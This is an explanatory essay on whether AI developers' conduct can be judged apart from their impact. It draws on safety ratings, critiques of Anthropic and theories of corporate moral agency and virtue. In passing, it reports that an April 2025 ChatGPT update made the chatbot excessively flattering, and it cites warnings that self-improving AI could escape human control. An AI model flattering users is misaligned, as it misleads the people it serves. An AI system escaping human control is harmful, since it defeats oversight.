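# Can AI developers be judged as moral agents apart from their consequences?

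## What are the two judgments, and why do they come apart for AI developers?

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. People judge these companies in two ways. Some ask how responsibly a company behaves, such as whether it tests its models for dangers before release or keeps promises that have become hard to keep. Others ask whether the world is better or worse off because the company exists.

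Anyone who rates a company's behaviour treats the company as a moral agent, meaning that it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, so others can fairly praise or blame it. Asking whether the world is better off doesn't require that assumption, since one can ask the same question about a flood or a new variety of wheat.

Philosophers have long argued over the same two judgments about people. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right or wrong ultimately depends only on how good or bad its consequences are. Their opponents think duties or intentions matter in themselves, so a person can act wrongly despite excellent results, or rightly despite terrible ones. For most companies the argument rarely matters in practice because the two judgments usually agree. A bakery that keeps its kitchen clean, for example, makes fewer people ill. For AI developers the judgments often conflict,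 sometimes within a single organisation.

### A ranking and a condemnation

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine developers on how responsibly they build and release advanced systems. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, leaves the grading to a panel of seven outside experts. The panel ranked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first, with a C+.

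Four months later the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". David Krueger, one of the seven graders, also signed it. The signatories' main complaint concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They write that Anthropic warns this could escape human control "yet races to build it first". In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on this one matter.

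Anthropic's poor grade partly explains how the top-ranked company can also be called the most guilty. It received only a C+, so it may simply be the best of a weak group. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, takes roughly this view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), arguing that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation requires. That would explain how a company can rank first and still be called "not safe". It does less to explain "most guilty", because that is also a comparison between companies, and Anthropic comes out worst in it.

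The facts may have changed, since the graders' evidence stopped at 3 June and Anthropic's filing to sell shares, which the critics cite, came in October. But *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the charges that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, brought against the company, including that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development. The July graders knew about that change, told Anthropic to reverse it, and still ranked the company first. No one outside the panel can tell whether Krueger changed position, because the institute publishes only averages and keeps each grader's marks confidential.

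The remaining explanation is that the graders and the signatories were answering different questions. Even this fits imperfectly, because in their statement the signatories judge both Anthropic's behaviour and the consequences of its work. They accuse the company of trading on a safety reputation while quietly weakening its pledges. They also fear that it will amass power and help build something nobody can control.

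Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, is a clearer example of a critic whom no grade could satisfy. People often ask her why she attacks Anthropic when worse companies exist. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she answers that anyone who tries to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without scientific consensus on its safety and the public's consent is doing evil. She adds that Anthropic's good reputation also does harm, because people hesitate to oppose an industry that seems to have a good guy in it. If she is right about that, a better grade for Anthropic could increase this harm.

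The same thing happens at the bottom of the ranking. Mistral, the French developer, got the worst marks for behaviour and defended itself partly by pointing to the good it does. In its reply, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It also argued that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

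### Conduct, character and impact

Conduct is what a developer decides and does, such as releasing a model before the tests have finished or publishing an embarrassing test result. A fair judge measures conduct against what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time. A conduct rating is a published grade of how responsibly a developer behaves.

Character means the stable dispositions that produce conduct, with the good ones called virtues and the bad ones vices. A single candid report is a piece of conduct, and it isn't enough to show the trait of candour. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, drew a similar distinction without using these terms. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped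 how much is at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well and raced anyway. He judged that neither company was acting responsibly, though he attributed different states of mind to their staff.

Impact is the difference a developer makes to how well things go, by existing or by acting as it does. An impact assessment here means an estimate of that difference, which requires a baseline, an alternative course of events to compare with the actual one. Suppose a developer's models cause 100 serious accidents in a year, and that without this developer a less careful rival would have taken its customers and caused 150. Against that baseline, the developer has prevented 50 accidents. If the baseline is instead a world in which nobody sells such models, the developer has caused those same 100 accidents. Elmore objects to Anthropic's choice of baseline when she accuses it of using "selective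 counterfactuals". She thinks the company compares itself with a world in which somebody worse builds the technology, and leaves out the world in which it helps to stop anyone from building it.

Consequences can also be expected or actual. Expected consequences are those a developer could foresee when it made a choice, each weighted by how likely it was. Actual consequences are what happened as a result. For example, a release might have a 98 per cent chance of saving 10 lives and a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. On average, it saves 9.8 lives and kills 20 people, an expected net loss of 10.2 lives. But 49 times out of 50, the release saves 10 lives and the developer appears to have chosen well.

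The example also shows why the two judgments are hard to separate fully. Judging a developer's conduct depends on what it should have known, and much of that concerns the likely results of its choices. For example, a company that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon does so because of the harm such a weapon would do. A conduct rating that ignored even foreseeable consequences would therefore be odd, and hardly anyone proposes one. The harder dispute is over whether the actual results, or the developer's total effect on the world, should also count.

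### Four combinations

If conduct and impact can vary independently, there should be four kinds of developer. The companies in the table below are invented. "Careful" and "careless" describe a company's conduct, and "beneficial" and "harmful" describe its actual impact, compared with a world in which the company never existed.

| | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Corvane tests each model for months and publishes its methods. Rivals copy them and catch faults they would have missed. | Dunmore tests just as thoroughly. Its success alarms its rivals, who cut their own testing to keep up, and one of them has a disaster. |
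| Careless | Kestle skips its tests and leaks its customers' private messages. The scandal produces a strict law, which prevents a far worse accident elsewhere. | Pryle skips its tests and releases a model that criminals use to shut down hospitals. No rival's model would have helped them. |

Corvane and Pryle are straightforward. Kestle was lucky, and few people would credit it for the law. Dunmore is harder to place in the table because its position depends on what its founders could have foreseen. If nobody could have guessed that rivals would cut corners, Dunmore was careful but unlucky. But a critic can say that founding the company was careless if any sensible person would have expected this, which would put Dunmore in the bottom row with Pryle.

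Some critics put real companies in Dunmore's position. *Anthropic and Dario's dream* (Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive) guesses that Anthropic is mostly honest with itself and sincere about being responsible, but objects to its plan. The essay argues that building gradually and testing along the way may reveal problems but doesn't show anyone how to solve them, and that the company meanwhile supplies a dangerous counter-narrative to other people's safety efforts. Mistral's account of itself, if correct, would put it in the beneficial column whatever its grade, though Mistral would probably reject the label "careless" for its row.

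### Why care may not reduce the harm

In the bakery, harm comes from carelessness, so more care means less harm. But the harm that worries critics of AI developers may have a different cause. If the danger is that superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to control it, a developer that scrupulously checks every release can still bring that danger closer by making the technology work better or by spurring on its rivals. Its care reduces the harm from its own mistakes but may not reduce the larger harm.

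Many industries have had critics who said something similar. AI is unusual because several developers, or senior people inside them, agree about the danger. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). These disclosures alone are weak evidence of what the company believes, since the law requires companies to list risks and a cautious lawyer will include every possible risk.

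Staff statements are better evidence. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent. Nolan also reports a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, called for tools to slow automated AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described the race towards recursive self-improvement as risky.

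Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave two reasons in a personal post why they build it anyway: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The second has become the standard defence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res (2026), summarises the company leaders' position as a belief that they cannot stop AI development but can race more safely than the competition. Their statements about pausing fit this position. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has voiced support for one, but none offers to pause first. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wants its rivals to stop at the same time, on terms everyone can verify.

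The defence uses a judgment about conduct to support one about impact. The premises are that the company is more careful than its competitors and that somebody will build the technology regardless, and the conclusion is that the world is better off with the company in the race. A good conduct rating therefore becomes part of the case for the company's existence. A critic can accept the claim about conduct and still reject the conclusion by denying that somebody else would inevitably have built the technology. Soares gives no confident answer on whether it is moral to build under these circumstances, but he insists that anyone who takes the job on acquires a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances, which is again a standard of conduct.

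Hubinger's post contains both judgments within a couple of sentences. As quoted in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, Hubinger thinks that Anthropic "is trying its best" and also that it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Newport was stunned, and compared the product to a weapon of mass destruction. A reader who takes that comparison seriously will find it almost irrelevant that Anthropic is trying its best.

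Some developers make no such admission. The index's graders found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced systems. A critic can't accuse them of building something they believe to be catastrophic, and has to argue instead that they should have known better, which depends on how strong the evidence of danger is.

### Three senses of "separable"

The question of whether it is coherent to judge a developer's behavior separately from its effects on the world combines three questions, which can have different answers.

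Two judgments are separable in meaning if one can vary while the other stays fixed. A drunk driver may get home without hitting anyone, and a sober driver well under the speed limit may kill a child who runs out from behind a van. Most people would still say that the drunk drove badly and the sober driver drove well, even if they would punish the drunk more severely had he killed someone. "Good knife" works differently, because we would not call a knife good but unlucky if it never cut anything properly. Is "responsible developer" more like "good driver" or "good knife"?

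Two judgments are separable in evidence if someone can reach one without first reaching the other. A kitchen inspector can grade a restaurant by reading the fridge thermometer and looking behind the oven, without counting sick customers. But inspectors check fridges only because somebody once established that warm chicken makes people ill. There is no record of past superintelligences going wrong, so nobody grading AI developers can be sure which precautions prevent harm, as a cold fridge does, and which only look good, as a clean tablecloth does.

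Two judgments can be used separately if one of them can settle a practical question alone. A driving examiner only needs to know how the candidate drives. A town council deciding whether to close the high street to cars learns very little from the examiner's files, because careful drivers also cause traffic. For a researcher with job offers from two AI developers, choosing between the offers seems to depend on how each developer behaves, but deciding whether to work for any such company seems to depend more on the effects that even careful developers have.

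Answering yes to one question does not settle the others. A car insurer will agree that a careful driver can have bad luck, and so accepts that driving well and avoiding crashes mean different things. It still sets premiums by counting crashes, because it can't watch its customers drive. Outsiders who want to judge an AI developer's conduct are often in a similar position, and the disaster they fear most may happen only once. They also have to decide whether a company with thousands of employees can act well or badly at all.

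## Can a company be a moral agent at all?

Seriously blaming a company presupposes that it meets some conditions that an object like a printer doesn't. The philosopher Philip Pettit set out three of them in the 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated*. The agent must face a choice in which something good or bad is at stake (value relevance). It must be able to understand what is at stake and get the evidence it needs to judge its options (value judgment). And it must have enough control to choose based on that judgment (value sensitivity).

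A dog that bites a postman can't judge what it is doing, and a person acting under a compulsion may judge well and still be unable to stop. Pettit exempts agents from blame if they completely lack the ability to judge their actions or the ability to control them. An agent in whom either ability is only impaired has an excuse, which may reduce the blame without removing it.

Christian List, who developed much of the theory of group agents with Pettit, divides the conditions for responsibility slightly differently in *Group Responsibility* (2019). A group agent is an organised group that forms its own goals and judgments and acts on them. To be responsible, it must have moral agency, meaning that it can make judgments about right and wrong and be guided by them. It must also have a free choice and the relevant information, or reasonable access to that information. List thus separates the ability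 to judge from the information needed to judge, so an AI developer might meet the first condition but not the second if it could weigh a danger but had no way of discovering it.

Neither version mentions a brain or a body. For List, basic agency requires only a representation of how things are, a goal, and the capacity to act on the two together. List accepts that a thermostat meets that standard. The harder question is whether a company can recognise moral reasons as well as pursue goals.

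### The ferry disaster

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing almost 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and nobody checked that they were shut. Captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore had dismissed the request.

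An inquiry found that the ferry operator, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards throughout. One legal commentator wrote that the whole company had "the disease of sloppiness". Yet no individual bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Pettit uses the case to argue that we should hold the company itself responsible, because otherwise we treat the failures of a badly run company as if they were a natural disaster.

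List agrees about the company but warns that a group isn't to blame for a harm just because blaming only individuals would leave too little blame, even if that is regrettable. Some harms may be nobody's fault. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that hurts people, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government did nothing wrong. The crowd isn't to blame either, because an accidental crowd isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed.

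Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, go further and call the idea of a "shortfall" confused, because a bad event doesn't produce a fixed amount of blame that someone must bear. I find this persuasive, and it matters especially for AI developers. After a catastrophe, the pressure to find someone to blame would be enormous, but it would be no evidence that the developer is a moral agent. The case for corporate responsibility has to start from how companies make decisions.

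### A decision that every member rejects

Pettit's best-known argument on this point uses a small company owned by its three employees. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electric shocks. They agree they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
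|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee has a sensible reason to vote against the sacrifice. But a majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks the loss is bearable. By the standard they all accepted, the company should buy the device.

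If the company votes only on the last question, it keeps the money and contradicts its own findings. If it votes on the first three questions and draws its conclusion from them, it buys a device that every owner voted against. The company's judgment therefore depends on its rule for combining opinions as well as on the opinions themselves. List gives a parallel case of three judges deciding a contract dispute, and explains that no democratic group answering several logically connected questions can always follow the majority on each one and be sure of staying consistent.

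The same thing could happen at an AI developer. Suppose a committee of three will release a model only if the testers have understood its dangers, its safeguards work, and the law allows it. The committee votes on each condition separately, and each member thinks a different condition isn't met. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the model is released, although all three members thought releasing it was a mistake. It is then true that the company judged the model fit to release, but this isn't shorthand for saying that its members did.

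The argument has limits, however. In both cases, the votes and the rule together fully determine the outcome. The members may also share responsibility for adopting a bad rule or going along with its results. But the example does show that a company's judgment isn't always the sum of its members' judgments.

Most companies don't vote on everything. Peter French, who began the modern debate in 1979, offered a broader account based on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who may decide what, and rules for telling when a decision counts as the company's own. An engineer who posts a model's files online without the company's approval has leaked the model, but if the engineer does the same thing after the company has approved the launch, the company has released it.

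French needed to show that a company's intentions are not just those of its directors. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) use an invented chemicals firm, Acme, to describe how the two can differ. Acme is committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. When its directors vote on a new product, they are supposed to reason from Acme's commitments and not their own, so a board of keen environmentalists might approve a polluting factory. They might not even know that a cleaner option existed, because junior staff had dropped it before the papers reached the board.

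### Is it only a metaphor?

The oldest objection is that all this is a figure of speech. Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that when we attribute a belief or an attitude to a group, we are indirectly attributing it to the group's members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that most industrial workers are. List replies that Quinton may well be right about the working class, which has no procedure for forming a collective view, but that a company has one. The safety device case is also a direct counterexample, because the company reaches a judgment that none of its members holds.

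Manuel Velasquez, a persistent critic of corporate moral agency, argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that its defenders make a simple logical mistake. They infer that a company is something more than its members because it has properties that no member has. A wall can be two metres tall when no brick in it is, but it doesn't follow that the wall is something more than bricks. Velasquez also holds that companies have only "as-if" intentions. We can predict a company's behaviour by treating it as if it wanted things, much as we say that water seeks its own level.

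I think the point about bricks works against anyone who believes that a company is a being separate from its staff. But a conduct rating only needs an organised group of people that can recognise moral reasons and change course because of them, which a wall can't do however its bricks are arranged.

The "as-if" worry is harder to dismiss. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* points out that a chess computer also acts on goals and beliefs, in a sense, but that nobody holds it morally responsible. Building moral rules into the machine wouldn't help, because a robot that can only follow its rules isn't regulating its own conduct. The essay concludes that a company with an ethics code is in the same position as the robot.

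Unlike that robot, a company contains people who understand what the rules are for. They can notice that a rule gives a monstrous result in a new case and get it changed. But if staff follow a safety checklist that nobody has the authority to question, the robot is a fair comparison. So some companies may be moral agents while others aren't. List accepts this, since on his view moral agency depends on how the organisation is built.

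### Who is in control?

Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that, even if companies have beliefs and intentions, we should nearly always excuse the company and blame the people who directed it. A company can act only through its members, so it has to do whatever they make it do. Bhargava and Velasquez compare it to a person who can't help committing a crime because an evil neuroscientist has tampered with their brain. We would excuse that person, and the same reasoning applies to the company.

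David Rönnegard thinks this question of autonomy can settle the debate by itself. He argues that even if a company had everything else a moral agent needs, it could not form an intention or act autonomously, so it can't bear responsibility distinct from that of its members.

The usual reply is that people depend on their parts too, since everything a person does depends on events in the brain that the person doesn't choose. Björnsson and Hess argue that the person is still responsible as long as their own commitments largely shape those events. A company's policies shape what its staff do in a similar way. List adds that if a surgeon replaced your cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, with a device that was itself an agent, you would still be the one who waved to a friend.

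The neuroscientist is a poor comparison for employees doing ordinary work. The neuroscientist is an outsider who overrides what the victim would otherwise have decided, whereas most employees carry out what the company has already decided and would be replaced if they refused. If a company would do the same thing next year with different staff, its policy explains the act better than anyone's private wishes do. The comparison fits much better when one person can override every policy at will, which is nearly the case at some AI developers.

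Even a successful reply shows only that a company has the capacities of a moral agent. As Bhargava and Velasquez point out, that doesn't show that it committed a particular wrong. Likewise, nearly all people are moral agents, but that doesn't make them guilty of any particular crime.

### Can a company feel guilty?

Amy Sepinwall, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, grants that a company might be a moral agent but denies that it could be blameworthy, because blame is only appropriate for something that can feel guilt, and companies feel nothing. In an essay for INSEAD Knowledge, Sepinwall adds that emotion is necessary for telling right from wrong, because to judge an act, one has to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end.

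In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, Sepinwall says that the law may still penalise companies to deter them. She says it may also damage a company as an indirect way of reaching the senior managers who deserve the blame, since the company is their project.

Björnsson and Hess answer that guilt keeps people's attention on the wrong they did when they would rather think about something else. It also makes them want to repair the damage for its own sake and not just to look better, and makes them more willing to accept burdens and change their ways. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have states with the same effects, and that this is enough for moral agency whether or not the company feels any pain.

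In their example, a rival reveals that Acme's new factory has polluted a river. Acme investigates, and its board formally accepts that the company is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the production line and starts an expensive clean-up. It also becomes almost excessively cooperative on other environmental matters, and its staff gradually grow more careful, though nobody planned this. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false.

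Acme may only be protecting its image, but Björnsson and Hess point out that a company can have a settled policy of compensating people it has harmed, and can follow it without working out each time whether doing so is in its interest. Human remorse also has some strategic origins. Björnsson and Hess suggest that, although a company feels no pain, having to overhaul its own habits and priorities puts it through a disruptive conflict that it would much rather avoid. They think this can satisfy whatever part of our anger is a desire for the wrongdoer to suffer.

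I doubt that this last substitute will satisfy many angry people. I find the rest of the account more convincing, and real developers have behaved like Acme. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot absurdly flattering. The company then published an account of its mistake, admitting that some expert testers had felt something was off and that it had launched the update anyway because other results looked good. It said it would treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking future launches. OpenAI thus attended to a fault, admitted it and announced a change of procedure. But a company that cared only about its reputation would do the same, so a single episode isn't enough to show whether OpenAI cared about anything more.

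Sepinwall's point about moral knowledge seems weaker to me. A company has no imagination of its own, but its employees do, and it can ask them or its customers what a decision would be like for those affected. If it arranges things so that nobody asks, that is a reason to criticise it.

Shoemaker (2019) accepts part of Sepinwall's view in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, agreeing that companies can do blameworthy things and yet lack what it takes to be targets of angry blame. This is consistent if, as Shoemaker argues, there are several kinds of responsibility. A conduct rating needs only a modest kind. To give a developer a C+, a grader has to believe that its choices reflect how it weighs moral reasons, but doesn't have to be angry with it or expect it to feel guilty.

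### Blame as a way of making companies responsible

Pettit also thinks we can hold a company responsible before it meets the conditions, much as parents often treat teenagers as responsible slightly before they are. Being treated that way helps teenagers become responsible. Similarly, if outsiders hold a company to account, its members have a reason to set up the committees and checks that allow it to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

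This works only if somebody can address the company and get an answer. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues that companies are "conversable" in this sense and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. AI developers are unusually conversable. They publish safety frameworks, their own rules for what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Critics quote these rules back at them whenever they seem to break one.

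Bhargava and Velasquez object that holding a whole group responsible punishes the innocent. A fine may deter managers, but it also falls on cleaners and customers who had no part in the wrong. They also worry that the individuals who did wrong will escape while people direct their anger at the company. These objections are serious for fines but weaker for a published grade, which does the cleaners very little harm, and a critic can blame both the company and its chief executive. List holds that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a company's decisions, for authorising them, or for designing the organisation that made them.

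However, Pettit's argument may justify publishing grades without showing that they are true. If the only reason to treat a company as responsible is that doing so will improve it, then rating its conduct is justified only by the good effects of rating. The claim that a developer *is* irresponsible, and not merely that it is useful to say so, can be true only if the company meets the conditions for responsibility now.

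### Which body is the agent?

The largest AI developers clearly face high-stakes choices, and they employ many people to study the dangers, so they can hardly claim to be unable to judge. Value sensitivity is the condition most in doubt, because the people who study the dangers may be unable to stop a launch they conclude would be wrong. Whether they can depends partly on who owns the company and who appoints its board.

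Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders together hold just over half of the shareholder votes. The laboratory has its own chief executive and publishes its own safety framework, so for many research decisions it looks like a group agent. But one group agent can be part of another, as a department is part of a university. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had sought more independence from Google for years without getting it. If Google decides to put a new model into its search engine, or sets a deadline that leaves too little time for testing, the laboratory may have judged correctly but lacked the power to act, in which case a fair critic would blame Google.

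At Meta, one founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes, so the voting example can't arise, and the comparison with the neuroscientist is somewhat persuasive. If he can reverse any policy, judging the company's largest decisions comes close to judging him. But the two still differ, because the company's structure settles thousands of smaller choices about testing and security that never reach him.

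On paper, OpenAI's structure almost fits the definition of value sensitivity. Under the arrangement it completed in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the business, which is a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit). The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can order the company to halt a release. Delaware's attorney general, who had to review the change, obtained a commitment that on questions of safety and security the directors would consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

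OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too much on a company's formal structure. In November 2023 the non-profit's board, which then had full legal control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board's judgment was OpenAI's judgment according to the organisation chart, but the staff and investors had more power than the chart showed. When the 2025 arrangement began, almost the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

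Anthropic divides control differently. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's filing to sell shares, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trustees therefore have little to gain from a higher share price. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share, which they hold through their own company. They must therefore combine seven opinions into one vote, which is the same problem that Pettit's three employees had.

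Anthropic is the company that trains the models and decides when to release them, not the trust or the founders' company. In List's terms, those two have authorising roles and can be to blame for what they permit. The trust matters to a judgment of Anthropic because it might make the company better able to act on moral reasons when doing so costs money. The trust's power has no end date, but others can amend its terms, so how much it protects depends on who can change them and how easily.

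List suggests that the law should require a powerful organisation in a high-stakes business to show, before it receives a licence, that it has procedures which make it fit to be held responsible. Even if the ferry company was too disorganised to count as a moral agent, on this view that would not excuse it, because it should never have been allowed to carry passengers. An AI developer that can't say who in the company can stop a dangerous release would fail the same test.

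## Can a company have a character, and how could outsiders know it?

A developer can be to blame for releasing one model too early without being a reckless company. Calling it reckless means that it has a lasting tendency to take bad risks and will probably take them again. Similarly, if a careful driver jumps a red light once because a passenger distracted her, she is to blame, but nobody would conclude that she is a reckless driver.

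People who judge AI developers often care more about how a company tends to act than about any single act. Someone deciding whether to rely on a promise from OpenAI, for example, wants to know what the company will do next year, in circumstances nobody can yet foresee. A company could be capable of acting on moral reasons, as moral agency requires, and still have no consistent way of acting, if each decision depended on who happened to be making it.

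### Adding up the staff

The simplest theory is that a company is honest if most of its people are honest. The philosopher Reza Lahroodi gives a counterexample, a church committee whose members are all open-minded about gay rights as individuals but closed-minded when they meet, perhaps because they want to be seen to follow the church's line or fear powerful people outside the group.

Stephanie Collins points out in *Corporate Vice* that a company's character can differ from that of its people. People who are scrupulously honest at home may keep home and work strictly apart and run a dishonest firm, while liars and cheats may work for a firm whose structure stops them from lying on the job. A leader's personality is therefore only evidence about the company's character. Collins allows that Elon Musk's arrogance, if he is arrogant, might be good evidence that Tesla is arrogant too, because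 he has so much influence there, but one would have to look at Tesla itself to check.

A defender of the simple theory can reply by counting only how people behave in their roles. The church committee is then closed-minded because each member is closed-minded on committee evenings. Miranda Fricker, in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009), accepts this reply for the committee but offers a harder case. The members of an amateur dramatics society may privately wish it would close, since every Thursday it takes over the town hall and all the parking spaces. As members, they are still committed to working wholeheartedly to keep it going. They have that commitment only because they belong to the society, so it can't come from adding up their private wishes.

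Fricker explains such cases through joint commitment, an idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Several people openly commit themselves to pursuing an aim together, and each may then rebuke anyone who drops out. Suppose a research team agrees to repeat its experiments once more, just to be sure. If one member moves on to something else instead, the others can demand an explanation. If the team commits to thoroughness for the right reasons and reliably achieves it, the team is thorough, even if some members are "passengers" who merely go along. Fricker calls members who don't even go along "stowaways". A group with stowaways lacks the virtue as a whole, and only the members who share the commitment have it.

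This describes a small safety team well, but Collins doubts that it can describe a large corporation, where hardly anyone shares a joint commitment and many workers feel alienated. Fricker's rule about stowaways also seems too strict for a developer with thousands of employees, because one engineer who privately ignored the safety policy would stop the whole company from counting as careful.

### Something close enough to a virtue

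Baddorf and McKay (2024) argue in *A Theory of Collective Virtue* that a company has a virtue if it has a tendency that imitates a person's virtue closely enough, even if its members don't commit to anything. The table gives the paper's conditions, with an example of how a cautious AI developer might meet each one.

| Condition | What it requires | A cautious developer |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The tendency shows in a suitable range of situations | Tests the models it uses internally as well as those it sells |
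| Stability | The tendency lasts | Still tests carefully after its head of safety leaves |
| Likeness of function | The tendency does the job that the trait does in a person | Gets warnings to people who can delay a launch, and sometimes delays one |
| Likeness of content | The tendency is directed at the same things | Has policies that concern harm to people, and not only lawsuits |

The last condition is the most controversial. Baddorf and McKay doubt that companies have beliefs or desires, because they doubt that companies have minds. But a written sentence can be about something without having a mind, and so can an organisation's official position. For example, the Roman Catholic Church's opposition to birth control explains some of what the Church does, whatever individual Catholics think.

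Breadth and stability help exclude luck. Fricker imagines a jury of prejudiced people whose biases happen to cancel out, and denies that the jury is truly fair-minded, because its fairness is an accident. Baddorf and McKay agree that accidental fairness is not enough, but if the legal system reliably picked jurors whose biases cancel out, they would credit the jury, or perhaps the system, with fairness. A developer could become cautious in a similar way, by giving an anxious safety team and an impatient sales team equal power over launches.

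Baddorf and McKay also discuss the philosopher Kendy Hess's version of the polluting firm Acme. An employee asks for proposals for a production line, and six colleagues in turn choose one and adjust it, for example to cut costs or protect workers. Every change is sensible and all the staff care about the environment, but the finished line poisons a river because nobody's job included checking for that. Baddorf and McKay call the company careless. One might object that a slightly different adjustment would have prevented the pollution, so this was bad luck rather than a settled trait. They answer that most careless drivers don't crash on any given trip. A company can therefore have a vice for years before anything goes wrong.

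According to Collins, a company's character includes its structure (who reports to whom and who can delegate what), its procedures for reaching decisions, and its ethos, such as what people treat as success and what they feel unable to say. A norm of overwork, for instance, can persist although everyone dislikes it, because each person believes that the others will conform and expect the same of them. Collins also includes emotions, without settling whether a company has to feel anything to have them.

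These parts can together produce a trait that no employee has. Collins imagines a company in which one person is forgetful at work, another miserly and a third selfish. At an AI developer, the forgetful one might lose complaints from people a chatbot had harmed. The miserly one might refuse to pay for a helpline, and the selfish one might drop the subject because pursuing it wouldn't lead to a promotion. If the company's procedures let this continue, the company is callous even though none of the three employees is.

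Kaeslin (2024) argues in *Virtuous Collective Attention* that policies and procedures do for a group what habit does for a person. Someone who has resolved to eat healthily but still craves sweets can't yet be relied on to do it. A group becomes reliable by creating rules that keep working when its members lose enthusiasm or leave. If this is right, a safety framework that staff actually follow is part of a developer's character, and rewriting it changes that character.

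### Is this really virtue?

Sean Cordell, a critic whom Baddorf and McKay try to answer, argues that such theories face a dilemma. If having a virtue requires the ability to reflect on its value, it is hard to see how a company could have one without having a mind. If it doesn't, a company's honesty looks more like the sharpness of a knife, which is useful but not morally creditable. Cordell would therefore talk only about desirable and undesirable features of an organisation's structure.

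Baddorf and McKay reply that companies are much closer to people than knives are. They also suggest that a company can reflect through its employees. If a developer asks some employees to consider whether it has become too secretive, and changes its rules because of their conclusions, it has done something very like examining its own character.

They think we would lose a lot by adopting Cordell's vocabulary. It makes sense to admire or disdain a company for its character, but not for a structural feature that merely has good or bad effects. Learning that your employer is vicious can also horrify you in a way that learning about an equally harmful flaw in its organisation chart would not. But this second point shows only that talk of virtue motivates people, not that such talk is true.

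If "responsible" meant only "usefully organised", anyone rating AI developers would face a more serious problem. We call a feature useful because of its effects, so raters would have to estimate a developer's effects before they could say whether it was responsible, and the two judgments would not be separable in meaning.

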